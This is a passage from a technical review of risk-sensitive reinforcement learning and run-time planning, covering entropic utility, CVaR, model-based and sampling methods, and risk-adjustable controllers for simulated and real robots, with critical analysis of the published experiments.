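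Granados and Pacheco demonstrated this on CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task. They trained a critic on Z at β = −1, −0.1, 0.1 and 1. The values and gradients were almost zero when β was negative, and orders of magnitude larger than an ordinary critic's when β was positive. Only one of the four settings produced an optimal policy. Because CartPole is deterministic, β should not have changed the best policy, so the failures were purely numerical.

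The problem also occurs without neural networks. Granados and Pacheco tested an agent in a 10-by-10 grid with a cliff, storing a separate value for each state and action. The agent took the shortest path, along the cliff, when β was positive and a longer path away from it when β was moderately negative. At β = −10, the values grew out of control and the agent could not reach its goal.

### Training on a pessimistic model

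Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, avoid the exponential critic by changing the model instead. Their method, rsVAC, builds on an identity that generalises the imaginary opponent in Whittle's and Moehle's work. For a negative β, entropic utility equals the minimum, over all alternative models q, of

(mean return under q) + (1/|β|) × KL(q, p),

where p is the true model and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence term is the opponent's penalty for implausible choices. For a positive β, the minimum becomes a maximum and the penalty counts against the score.

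On the short route at β = −0.1, the opponent's best choice is to raise the chance of a collision from 10% to 69%. The mean return under that model is −10.7, and the divergence of 1.004 adds 10.04. The total is −0.68, which is the entropic utility found earlier.

The algorithm has four parts:

1. It fits neural networks to the recorded transitions and rewards, as a model of the real environment.
2. It trains a second model that is more pessimistic or more optimistic, depending on β, with a penalty for departing from the first.
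3. It simulates short runs in the second model, starting from states the agent has really visited, and adjusts each reward for the divergence between the two models.
4. It trains an ordinary actor-critic algorithm on those runs.

The actor-critic algorithm in the last step is risk-neutral, and all of the risk preference is in the model. The method does stochastic planning with a learned model and doesn't need exponentials of the return.

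This method is approximate. The networks predict normally distributed outcomes, so the second model may be unable to represent the opponent's best choice, such as making a rare collision common. For a risk-averse controller, the weaker opponent finds a higher minimum, which makes the policy look safer than it is. For a risk-seeking controller, the same limitation makes the policy look less attractive than it is.

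Granados and colleagues first tested rsVAC on a grid with a cliff. Their parameter is the reciprocal of β, so the values here are converted. At β = 1 the agent took the shortest path and occasionally fell. At β = −2 it avoided the cliff entirely but took longer. A risk-neutral agent rarely fell.

In another test, an agent crossed a square that extended 7 units to either side of its centre line. The reward for leaving through the bottom edge was larger closer to the side walls, but leaving through a side wall brought a large penalty. At β = −0.5, most runs ended within 2.8 units of the centre line. At β = 0.5, most ended more than 5.6 units from it, next to a wall. At β = 0.01, which is nearly risk-neutral, most ended in between.

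### Keeping the exponentials in range

Granados and Pacheco's later method, rsEAC, needs no model of the environment. It keeps the exponential equation, but its network outputs the logarithm of Z and so never has to represent a huge or tiny number. The exponentials then appear only in the size of the training updates. To control them, rsEAC rescales all the updates in a batch by the same factor and limits the exponent to the range from −5 to 5.

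The limit prevents extreme updates but makes them less accurate. After rescaling, the exponential factors of two samples in a batch can differ by a factor of at most about 148, even if the exact ratio is in the millions. The critic therefore no longer follows the exact gradient, and the distortion is likely to be largest when β is far from zero.

Granados and Pacheco prove that the gradient of a deterministic policy depends on the slope of the critic's value, so the actor also doesn't need to compute the exponential of that value. The exact formula requires states drawn from a pessimistic or optimistic version of the environment. The algorithm uses states from its memory instead, and the proof that this still improves the policy covers only policies with a separate entry for each state.

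With these changes, the critic learned optimal policies on CartPole at all four values of β. The researchers then used a pendulum task in which the rewards became noisy when the cart moved slightly to the right of centre. The agent sought out the noisy region at β = 1 and avoided it at β = −1, and its mean return was high in both cases. R-AC, an earlier actor-critic method by Noorani, Mavridis and Baras that trains its critic on Z, learned poor policies.

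### Results on simulated robots

The researchers also tested both methods on harder tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used to test robot controllers. The tasks came from a 2023 paper by Luo and colleagues, who added zero-mean random rewards to part of each robot's track. A cautious controller should avoid that part. In each experiment, the researchers trained every algorithm ten times with different random seeds and recorded the mean return and the share of time the robot spent in the noisy region.

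Granados and colleagues tested rsVAC on the pendulum, HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Swimmer (a snake-like robot). rsVAC learned to avoid the noise. It also learned faster and reached higher returns than three earlier risk-averse methods, including the one by Noorani and colleagues. The strongest of the others, mean-variance policy iteration (MVPI), also avoided the noise but had lower mean returns.

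Granados and Pacheco tested rsEAC on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and a four-legged robot called Ant, choosing β from −0.05, −0.01 and −0.0025. rsEAC beat R-AC on every task. Its final performance was similar to MVPI's on HalfCheetah and Swimmer, and better on Ant, the most complex of the three. They did not compare it with rsVAC, so it isn't clear whether learning a model is worth the extra work. They caution that their changes may not stabilise training in every setting, and that β needs tuning for each task.

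These tasks are a limited test of risk sensitivity. In the rsEAC experiments, the robots received the same reward for moving in either direction, so a controller could avoid the noise while giving up little or no reward. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10, entropic utility at β = −0.01 subtracts a penalty of 0.01/2 × 100 = 0.5 for each step in the noisy region. With equal rewards, a controller will avoid that region whether the penalty is 0.5 or 0.05. The benchmark therefore tests whether an algorithm can detect noise and learn stably, but not whether it gives up the right amount of reward for safety. Testing that would require a noisy region that also gives more reward, with the extra reward above the penalty in some trials and below it in others.

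## Planning at run time with sampled outcomes

Training a policy in advance can take minutes or days, but a controller that plans while it runs may have a twentieth of a second to simulate outcomes, score them and act. It can plan from its current state, though, with its latest information about the world. It uses the same risk measures as before but computes them from far fewer samples, and a danger that appears in none of the samples has no effect on the score.

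### Sampling-based MPC

The most direct method tries out many plans in simulation. At each control step, the program does the following:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Propose K action sequences, usually by adding random variations to the plan from the previous step.
3. Draw N sequences of disturbances, such as gusts of wind.
4. Simulate every plan under every sequence of disturbances, which gives N returns per plan.
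5. Reduce each plan's N returns to one score with a risk measure.
6. Combine the best plans into a new plan. If time allows, go back to step 2 and propose variations on it.
7. Take the first action of the new plan, then start again from the resulting state.

None of this needs a gradient, so the simulator can include collisions and other abrupt events.

There are two common ways to carry out step 6. The cross-entropy method keeps the best-scoring plans, perhaps the top tenth, and draws the next batch from a normal distribution with their mean and spread. The proposals narrow over several rounds. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) takes a weighted average of all the plans, with weights proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is called the temperature. A plan that scores 2 points higher than another gets 7.4 times the weight at λ = 1 and 1.2 times the weight at λ = 10. The average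 is a plan that the program has not simulated. If some good plans pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, their average may hit it.

*Trajectory Optimization Under Stochastic Dynamics Leveraging Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Sharma and Singh, 2025) combines the two methods in a planner for cars. The planner samples target speeds and lane positions instead of individual pedal and steering commands, so it has fewer numbers to search over. From each batch, it keeps the plans with the lowest collision risk, then selects those that score best on the planning objective and uses MPPI-style weights to update the distribution for the next batch.

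Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras (2022) point out in *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* that ordinary MPPI is a deterministic method. It varies the plans randomly but simulates them without noise. An engineer who adds noise to the simulator but still simulates each plan only once will get a risk-seeking controller by accident, because plans that happened to be lucky receive most of the weight. On average, a plan's weight is then proportional to E[exp(return/λ)], which ranks plans by entropic utility with β = 1/λ. In the example with three delivery routes, the gamble would get more than half of the total weight at λ = 10. Simulating each plan many times and applying the risk measure before weighting the plans avoids this.

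Yin and colleagues did so for a 1/28-scale racing car on a track with ten obstacles. At each control step, their program simulated 1,024 plans under 300 disturbances each and penalised plans whose CVaR was worse than a set limit. Over 100 simulated laps, the car had 80% fewer collisions than with ordinary MPPI, which used the same total number of simulated runs. On the real car, with ten laps for each controller, collisions fell from 20.3 to a still high 9.0 per lap, while average lap time rose by 4%, from 7.11 to 7.38 seconds. A very strict limit with α = 0.1 made overall performance worse, which the researchers attribute to the time inconsistency of CVaR.

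Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty*, simulated a robot arm that pushes a box into a slot. The box has 8.75 mm of clearance on each side, and the camera's estimate of the slot's position has a standard deviation of 12 mm. The planner tested 64 plans against 16 possible slot positions. It succeeded in 6 of 11 trials at α = 0.5, 8 at α = 0.1 and 9 at α = 0.05. The box or arm struck something in three trials at α = 0.5 and in none at the other settings. The results were better at lower α, as expected, but a gap as large as the one between 6 and 9 successes would arise about a third of the time even if α made no difference.

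With so few samples, the nominal α can also be misleading. The program averages the worst αN samples, with αN rounded up to a whole number. For N = 16 and α = 0.05 this is one sample, so the planner was maximising the worst of 16 outcomes. *RCSP* (2026), which describes a planner for robot navigation, uses CVaR to avoid scoring a plan by its worst outcome alone, because one extreme or noisy run can then determine the score.

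### Trees with chance nodes

The plans in sampling-based MPC are usually open-loop, so their scores don't account for the ability to react to events. A search tree can represent reactions. Its decision nodes branch into the available actions, and its chance nodes branch into the possible outcomes of an action, each with a probability. The planner works back from the ends of the tree, taking the best branch at each decision node and combining the branches into one score at each chance node. A risk-neutral planner averages them, and a risk-sensitive one applies its risk measure. Stochastic MuZero, a planner for games with chance events, learns its chance nodes from data.

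Most trees are too large to build in full. Monte Carlo tree search, used by the Go program AlphaGo, simulates one run after another from the current state and simulates more runs for actions that look promising. It normally stores only the average result of each action, which is enough for a risk-neutral planner, but a search that uses CVaR must store the distribution of each action's results.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, developed two such searches. Each simulated run works as follows:

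1. At a decision node, the program randomly reweights the outcomes stored for each action and computes the CVaR of the result. Scores for actions with few stored outcomes vary more, which gives those actions a chance to be tried.
2. It adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and takes the action with the highest total.
3. It draws the next state from the model and repeats these steps. When it reaches a new node, a simple fixed policy finishes the run.
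4. Working back up, it adds each action's reward to the discounted value of the next state and stores the sum in that action's distribution.
5. It sets the value of each decision node to the average of its actions' CVaRs, weighted by how often it has tried them.

After the last run, the program takes the action with the highest CVaR at the root. One version, CATSO, stores outcomes rounded to a grid of values. The other, PATSO, stores the values themselves and merges the closest pair when it runs out of space.

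Both versions use a single number to represent everything after the next state, so the search maximises nested CVaR, not the CVaR of the whole return. Trinh and colleagues prove that the expected error in the root's value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n runs, so halving the error takes about four times as many runs. Rounding or merging outcomes adds an error proportional to 1/α. The main proof covers a grid fixed in advance and unlimited storage, but the experiments used an expanding grid and limited storage.

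They tested the searches in five small environments, using 10,000 to 100,000 simulated runs for planning. The baselines were three risk-neutral tree searches. The table gives the number of catastrophes in 200 test runs, averaged over 50 repetitions, and the CVaR of the returns. For the baselines, it gives the range of catastrophe counts and the best CVaR. Returns in the maze appear to be rescaled.

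| Environment | α | Catastrophes: baselines | CATSO | PATSO | CVaR: best baseline | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure: safe reward or risky prize | 0.25 | 120 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 2 | 2 |
| Road network with rare high costs | 0.05 | 2.8–3.4 | 3.4 | 0 | −31.6 | −31.4 | −28.2 |
| Windy shortcut beside a cliff | 0.05 | 7.7–8.1 | 0 | 0 | −13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeated bets with possible bankruptcy | 0.25 | 21–23 | 2.0 | 8.5 | −16.0 | −5.6 | −13.7 |
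| Maze with a guarded short path | 0.25 | 60–62 | 1.3 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

PATSO had no catastrophes in four of the five environments. CATSO did better at betting but was no safer than the baselines on the road network. Its estimate of the root value there was still much closer to the correct one than PATSO's, with an error of 1.4 against 5.1, so a good value estimate evidently doesn't guarantee a safe choice of action.

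Trinh and colleagues designed the environments so that the mean and CVaR favour different actions, which makes it easy to outperform risk-neutral searches. In the treasure task, the safe choice returns 2. The risky one returns 500 with probability 0.4 and −10 otherwise, so its mean is 194. The baselines had 120 "catastrophes" in 200 runs because they kept making the risky choice. That choice was sensible, since few operators would give up 192 points on average to avoid losing 10. The full table of results has no mean returns, so it is hard to tell how much the extra safety reduced them in the other tasks. The experiments show that storing distributions works, but a comparison with other risk-averse searches would be more informative.

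Planning is harder when the controller cannot observe the state directly and has to plan with a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. This setting is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) extends nested CVaR to POMDPs with a search that evaluates every action at each belief, which is thorough but requires a lot of computation.

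*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) takes a simpler approach. It replaces the expected cost of each step with the CVaR of that cost and changes nothing else in the planner, so any existing POMDP planner can use it. However, it can understate the risk of a whole run when the costs of different steps are linked. Suppose a road has a 10% chance of being blocked, and a blockage costs 3 per step. Once the vehicle has seen the blockage, every later cost is certain, so CVaR leaves it unchanged. The planner then averages the blocked runs with the clear ones, just as a risk-neutral planner would.

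### Scenario trees and decisions that can wait

Control engineers use a similar structure, called a scenario tree, in stochastic MPC. Each path through the tree is a scenario, or one possible sequence of disturbances. The planner chooses the actions for all scenarios in a single optimisation problem, but two scenarios must have the same actions until they branch, because the controller cannot distinguish them before then.

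The tree therefore accounts for the value of waiting for information. Suppose collisions on the short delivery route happen only when the road is icy, which is 10% of the time. The vehicle can first drive to a lookout, at a cost of 1, to see whether the road is icy and then choose a route.

| Plan | Return if clear | Return if icy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Long route | 5 | 5 | 5 |
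| Lookout, then choose | 9 | 4 | 8.5 |

The lookout has the highest mean and, for any α above 0.125, the highest CVaR. An open-loop planner would never use the lookout, because it has to fix the route before the vehicle gets there, so the detour would only lower the return by 1.

Halvdansson, Bernardino and Knudsen (2026) note in *Accounting for Optimal Control in the Sizing of Isolated Hybrid Renewable Energy* that the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps at which the tree branches. With three possible disturbances per step, 12 steps give 531,441 scenarios. An engineer can let the tree branch for only the first two steps and use a single forecast after that, which leaves nine scenarios. The controller will replan before it reaches the later steps, which limits the loss from this simplification.

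Sampling also keeps the search tree small. *DESPOT* (2016), a planner for POMDPs, draws K sequences of random numbers in advance. Each sequence determines how the world responds to any series of actions, and the tree includes only the branches that occur under at least one sequence. With three actions and three possible observations per step, a full tree ten steps deep has about 3.5 billion leaves, while DESPOT's tree with K = 100 has at most 5.9 million.

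Halvdansson and colleagues avoid the tree in their controller for an offshore energy system with a gas turbine, a wind farm and a battery. They find the best next action for each wind scenario separately, rank these actions and take the one at a chosen quantile. The calculations can run in parallel, and a neural network can replace the optimiser. However, each calculation assumes its scenario is certain, so it assigns no value to waiting. In the delivery example, the best first action is the short route if the road is clear and the long route if it is icy. The lookout is not the best action in either scenario, so it would not appear in the ranking.

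### Dangers missing from the samples

If an event has probability p, N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Ten samples miss a 10% event 35% of the time, and 1,000 samples miss a 0.1% event 37% of the time. A planner needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once, which is about 30 for a 10% event and 3,000 for a 0.1% event.

If a planner estimates the short route's CVaR at α = 0.1 from ten runs, its estimate is the worst of the ten returns. This is −20, the correct value, 65% of the time. Otherwise it is 10, and the planner takes the short route. A more cautious setting wouldn't help then, because all ten returns are 10.

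Missing a rare event does little harm unless the event is severe. If the chance of a collision were 0.1%, the short route's CVaR at α = 0.1 would be 9.7, and a planner that missed the collision would be wrong by only 0.3. But if a collision had the same chance and a return of −10,000 instead of −20, the CVaR would be about −90.

Comparing many plans makes the problem worse. Suppose each of 64 plans has a 10% chance of a collision, and the planner tests each one with 16 new samples. Each plan has an 18.5% chance of showing no collision, so about 12 of them look safe, and the planner picks one of those. Testing all the plans on the same 16 disturbances reduces this effect. If the same disturbances endanger every plan, the planner misses the danger only 18.5% of the time.

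Sharma and Singh showed in experiments how large the error can be. They estimated CVaR from two, four or six samples per plan, and every plan the optimiser finally chose had an estimated collision risk of zero. They then tested these plans with many more runs. The table shows the collision rates for the CVaR planner in the setting with one moving obstacle and strong, lopsided noise.

| Samples per plan | Median collision rate | Worst collision rate |
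|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.3% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 36.3% |
| 6 | 3.5% | 22.2% |

The paper's own method simulates N² runs, picks N representative ones for the computationally demanding collision checks, and uses a different measure of risk. With six checks, it reduced the median collision rate in this setting to 1.4% and the worst to 15.2%. Some of the improvement may come from simulating 36 runs instead of six. In the same setting with strong, normally distributed noise, the worst rates were almost equal.

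Replanning can help, because a later batch of samples may reveal the danger while the vehicle can still avoid it. Sharma and Singh found that replanning countered some of the effects of noise. But replanning can do harm when a choice is irreversible. Suppose a vehicle has five chances to turn onto the short route, draws ten new samples at each, and turns the first time none of the ten contains a collision. There is an 88% chance that it will take the short route.

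One remedy is importance sampling. The program draws dangerous outcomes more often than they occur, then gives each a smaller weight to compensate. If it simulates collisions half the time instead of 10% of the time, it gives each collision a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each safe trip a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The mean is still 0.5 × 0.2 × (−20) + 0.5 × 1.8 × 10 = 7, but the chance that ten samples include no collision is now only 0.1%.

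For entropic utility, the ideal sampling distribution is the pessimistic model from the previous section, which raises the chance of a collision to 69% at β = −0.1. Every weighted sample of exp(βX) then has the same value, so one sample gives the exact answer. But finding this distribution requires knowing which disturbances are dangerous and how bad they are, both of which can differ between plans. Yin and colleagues mention an importance-sampling method for very small values of α but do not use it.

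### Bounds on what the samples missed

A planner can also allow for dangers that its samples may have missed. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, build on a 2019 bound by Thomas and Learned-Miller that requires the worst possible return to be known. For n samples and a probability of error δ, it uses the margin

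s = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

The program computes a lower bound on the CVaR by assuming that a fraction s of all outcomes have the worst possible return and filling the rest of the worst fraction α with the worst returns it has observed.

Suppose 1,000 simulated trips on the short route are all safe. With δ = 0.05, the margin s is 0.039. At α = 0.1, the bound is (0.039 × −20 + 0.061 × 10)/0.1, or about −1.6. A planner that relies on this bound would still take the long route, and would need about 5,400 safe trips before switching. If s is larger than α, the bound is the worst possible return. A better bound needs at least 150 samples at α = 0.1, 600 at α = 0.05 and 15,000 at α = 0.01.

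The bound is this conservative because it holds for any distribution with a known worst return. If the planner also knows that a trip can return only 10 or −20, about 180 safe trips are enough to justify the short route with the same confidence.

Pariente and Indelman introduce a method that computes bounds with a faster sensor model and widens them to allow for the difference between that model and the original. The planner can then discard any action whose best possible score is below another action's worst. In three simulated tasks, the faster model made the bounds about 8 to 21 times faster to compute for fixed action sequences, and about five times faster for a neural-network policy in one of the tasks.

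The bounds correctly separated a safe path from a dangerous one in every task, though the researchers had chosen clearly different paths. In one task, the estimated difference between the models was larger than α. In that case the theory gives little more than the range of the sampled returns, so the separation probably came from the extreme samples.

Safety guarantees also weaken as the controller replans. Enwerem and colleagues prove that if a plan meets their CVaR safety constraint at level α at each of T steps, the chance that all T plans are safe is at least 1 − αT. At α = 0.05, this bound falls to zero after 20 steps, which is one second at their control rate. The true chance may be much higher because successive plans overlap.

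### Computing time

The number of samples a planner can use depends mostly on the simulator. Yin and colleagues simulated 307,200 runs of a simple car model 44 times a second on one consumer graphics card. Enwerem and colleagues needed about 1.2 seconds to simulate 1,024 runs with detailed contact physics on one processor core, 24 times the 50 milliseconds between control steps. Sorting the results to find the CVaR took a negligible part of that time.

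Starting each search from the previous plan saves some computation. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* that a controller that starts this way can become stable as it learns the system's parameters, even if it doesn't fully optimise each new plan.

Rare events still require many samples. Testing all 1,024 of Yin and colleagues' plans on 3,000 disturbances each, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a 0.1% event, would cut the control rate from 44 to about four decisions a second. Retesting only the final plan on 3,000 new disturbances would add about 1% to the work, and would also check the averaged plan that MPPI never simulates. The disturbances have to be new because the planner chose the plan for its good results on the old ones. If the plan fails, the controller needs a safe fallback, such as braking.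 Testing one plan after another until one passes would again risk picking a plan that was merely lucky.

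## Adjusting a controller from cautious to aggressive

An engineer can change how much risk a controller takes by training a new policy, by giving one policy the risk level as an input, or by changing a parameter in a run-time planner.

| Method | Cost of another level | When the level can change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | Another training run | When the controller switches to a different stored policy |
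| Risk-conditioned policy | None, if training covered the level | At any control step |
| Run-time planner | A new score for each plan, or some extra search | Whenever the controller replans |

### What each method costs

Training a separate policy for each risk level requires no new algorithm. RAPTOR's policies each took under three minutes to train. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained five policies for a four-legged robot, with α from 0.05 to 0.75, and each took about 15 minutes on one workstation. A robot can store all five, but an operator who wants a risk level between theirs has to wait for another training run.

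A risk-conditioned policy can be adjusted without retraining. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) developed one for a wheeled robot in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*. At the start of each simulated run, their program draws a random risk level and keeps it for the whole run. It feeds the level to the actor and the critic along with the sensor readings. When the networks learn from stored experience, the program can either keep the original level or draw a new one for each stored step. Drawing a new level is valid because the result of an action does not depend on why the robot chose it.

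The researchers tested the policies in 50 simulated environments not used for training. Two risk-conditioned networks trained with redrawn risk levels, one for each of two risk measures, averaged 0.64 collisions per run with a narrow field of view and 0.26 with sparse sensors. Four networks, each trained for a single setting, averaged 0.91 and 0.68 at the same settings. On average, then, training a policy on a range of risk levels did not make it less safe at individual levels.

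Sampling-based MPC applies the risk measure only after the simulations, so the planner can score the same returns at a new risk level with little extra computation. A tree search can also reuse its work. In *Risk-Averse Traversal of Graphs with Stochastic and Correlated Edge Costs*, Lamarre and Kelly (2025) plan long drives for a Mars rover by finding the best plan for each possible CVaR cut-off. α determines only which of these plans the search keeps, so the search can continue from where it stopped when α changes. However, its computing time grows exponentially with the number of uncertain stretches of terrain, while a trained network computes its action in one pass.

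Choi and colleagues presented their results as evidence that an operator can change a robot's risk level at run time without a planner, contrary to what some researchers had argued. Later work on legged robots supports their conclusion.

### Legged robots on steps, ramps and grass

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained a single policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, that takes the risk level as part of the operator's command. They modified proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard risk-neutral method, so that its critic predicts the distribution of returns instead of the mean.

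Their main risk measure, the Wang measure, comes from insurance pricing. It changes the weight of every outcome without ignoring any. For normally distributed returns, the score is the mean minus the risk parameter times the standard deviation. The parameter ran from 1.5 at the cautious end to −1.5 at the risk-seeking end. If the worst outcome has a probability of 10%, its weight is 59% at the cautious end and 0.3% at the other. (The paper's table of hardware results reverses these signs, but its labels are clear.)

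On a simulated obstacle course, the cautious robot came down steep stairs safely on every attempt, but it would not climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. The risk-seeking robot usually got over the barrier but fell on most trips down the stairs. An operator would do best to change the risk setting along the way, but a policy trained for one risk level does not allow this.

The researchers then commanded the real robot to walk up steps of two heights.

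| Step | Setting | Refusals | Failed attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 cm | Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 27 cm | Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 27 cm | Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 41 cm | Cautious | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Neutral | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 41 cm | Risk-seeking | 0 | 7 | 0 |

These counts follow from the published percentages, which fit eight tries per setting on the lower step and seven on the higher. The paper's text instead gives seven for the lower step and eight for the higher.

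The robot couldn't climb the higher step at any risk setting, and only the cautious robot usually declined to try, which is strong evidence that the setting works. On the lower step, the risk-seeking robot had the most successes and the fewest failed attempts. A gap like five successes to two would arise by chance about a third of the time, so this doesn't establish that boldness helps. But a half-hearted attempt at a step may well be more dangerous than a committed one or none.

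In simulation, more cautious policies generally earned higher average returns. The researchers suggest that risk-seeking policies pursued high-reward actions that often failed. This may explain why those policies did worse than the neutral policy, but not why cautious policies did better than it, since the neutral policy was supposed to maximise the average return. The researchers trained each version only once, so part of the difference may come from variation between training runs.

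Zeng and Dixit tested their separate policies on a smaller four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Each policy maximises the mean return subject to a floor on its CVaR, and the floor rises as returns improve during training. They trained the policies in simulation on flat ground, then compared them with PPO in eight simulated settings with conditions absent from training.

The policy for α = 0.05 had nearly twice PPO's mean return and CVaR when the speed readings had drifting errors or the motor commands were delayed. The paper's abstract reports this advantage for unseen environments generally, but it applies only to these two settings. Low values of α also did best on rough ground and under random pushes. The policy for α = 0.25 did best when the friction varied or old sensor readings replaced new ones, and PPO did best on a slope and with altered motor gains.

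The researchers then tested two of the policies and PPO on the real robot, on flat ground, a ramp, and turf with soft cones hidden underneath. Both policies and PPO always succeeded on flat ground, where PPO was the fastest.

| Policy | Ramp: success | Ramp: reward per second | Turf: success | Turf: reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 0.95 | 85% | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 1.32 | 60% | 1.14 |
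| PPO | 30% | 1.18 | 55% | 1.09 |

The most cautious policy took short steps and failed to get up the ramp 30% of the time. PPO was quick but lost its balance when a foot hit something unexpected. The intermediate policy did best on the ramp, though its lead over α = 0.05 could easily be chance, because there were few runs. The paper reports 15 per policy and terrain, but its percentages fit 20. Even so, ranking the policies by caution would not have predicted these results well, because the safest policy on turf was not the safest on the ramp.

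### Smooth and sudden changes

With a known model and a finite number of states and actions, the best policy changes in jumps as β varies. Marthe and colleagues prove that under entropic utility it stays the same over whole intervals of β. At a switching value, it usually changes one action in one state at one time step. The change may have little effect if the controller rarely reaches that state. In the delivery example, the only action is the choice of route, so a switch changes the entire route.

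The two policies have equal scores at the switching value, so a small error in β near that value lowers the controller's score only slightly, though the route it takes may be completely different. Marthe and colleagues also argue that there is no practical way to know in advance how many switches lie between two settings of β.

The rover study shows how uneven the changes can be. Lamarre and Kelly used real orbital images to simulate a drive across the floor of Jezero Crater. The map has four stretches of uncertain terrain. The rover covers 150 metres per sol (a Martian day) where it can drive itself and 20 metres where people must guide it. The probabilities come from assumed rock densities, and similar stretches tend to be easy or hard together. The table shows the drive time, in sols, under the best plan for each α.

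| α | Plan | Mean time | Mean of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Try the shortest route first | 27.4 | 51.4 |
| 0.3 | Inspect similar terrain nearby, then choose | 27.7 | 44.6 |
| 0.2 | Go straight to a different shortcut | 28.0 | 40.6 |
| 0.1 | Take the long, certain route | 38.8 | 38.8 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.2 adds 0.7 sols to the mean time and saves 10.7 sols in the worst tenth of cases. Lowering it further to 0.1 adds another 10.7 sols to the mean and saves only 1.9 more in the worst tenth. An operator choosing between 0.2 and 0.1 could not predict this from the α values alone and would need to see the resulting times.

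At α = 0.3, the rover makes a short detour to look at terrain it doesn't need to cross. The search has no explicit goal of gathering information. The detour is worthwhile because the first stretch helps the rover predict the others, much as the lookout does in the delivery example. This plan's worst possible outcome is worse than the α = 1 plan's, but much less likely.

On a second map, with nine uncertain stretches, α values of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 each gave a different plan. When the researchers made the stretches independent, all three values gave the same plan.

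A learned policy can respond more gradually. With sparse sensors and redrawn training levels, the wheeled robot of Choi and colleagues averaged 0.19, 0.29, 0.42 and 0.55 collisions per run at α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. When training reused the original levels instead, the average barely changed between α = 0.25 and 0.75 (0.37, 0.38 and 0.39), then rose to 1.00 at α = 1.

Smoothness can also do harm. Suppose a robot should pass an obstacle on the left at one risk level and on the right at another. If the network's steering command changes continuously with the level, then at some level in between it steers at the obstacle. Testing only the two ends of the range would miss this.

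### Levels outside the training range

Schneider and colleagues report that their policy stayed stable at risk levels beyond those used in training, and became more cautious or more risk-seeking as expected. This is useful if it holds up, but they give no failure rates for those levels. Training doesn't guarantee this behavior, since a network's output for an unfamiliar input depends on how the network extrapolates.

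A more common mismatch occurs when a controller learns return distributions while acting risk-neutrally, and the engineer applies CVaR only after training. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated boat that had to avoid obstacles in water with hidden vortices. The table shows how often the boat reached its goal.

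| α at run time | Easy course | Hard course |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 30.7% | 17.3% |
| 0.5 | 54.7% | 43.3% |
| 0.75 | 92.0% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 92.7% | 73.3% |

The "cautious" settings were far more dangerous. At α = 0.25 on the easy course, nearly all the failures were collisions or departures from the test area. Successful runs averaged 83 seconds, compared with 35 at α = 1, and used less energy. This suggests that the boat moved slowly, which gave the currents more time to push it off course.

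There are two good reasons to distrust the low α settings. The learned distributions describe what happens if the boat acts risk-neutrally after its next action, which it doesn't do at α = 0.25. The controller also reapplies the same α at every step, which can make it depart from the plan it chose earlier. Training at every level of α would fix the first problem but not the second.

Zhang and colleagues varied the weights on different parts of the return distribution during training. At run time, their controller scores each action under the most pessimistic weights within a set distance of equal weights. It reached the goal in 97.3% of easy runs and 86.7% of hard ones. With risk-neutral choices, the new network already reached the goal in 96.0% and 82.7% of runs, so most of the gain over the original network came from training.

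The distance that worked best in separate validation runs was also tiny, so the best "robust" boat was almost risk-neutral. That distance is equivalent to EVaR at a level of about 0.995, which subtracts only a tenth of a standard deviation from the mean when returns are normally distributed.

A network can also fail to respond to its risk input. Before *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) extended the method to language models, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to make a model's caution adjustable by telling it to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold t. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a mistake lost t/(1 − t) points, so answering raised the expected score exactly when the chance of being right was above t. Although t varied throughout training, the trained model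 declined to answer about equally often whatever t was. An engineer should therefore test whether the input has an effect before relying on it.

### Risk settings and failure rates

When α is part of the objective, it does not limit how often a controller fails, so setting α = 0.1 does not mean that the controller fails 10% of the time. The cautious ANYmal still failed in half of its tries on the lower step.

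As a constraint, CVaR does limit failures, and more strictly than α suggests. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses such constraints to steer a robot through crowds. If a safety margin is normally distributed and its CVaR at α = 0.1 is at least zero, the chance of violating the margin is at most about 4%. This limit applies to one obstacle at one moment, and the chance of at least one violation grows over a run.

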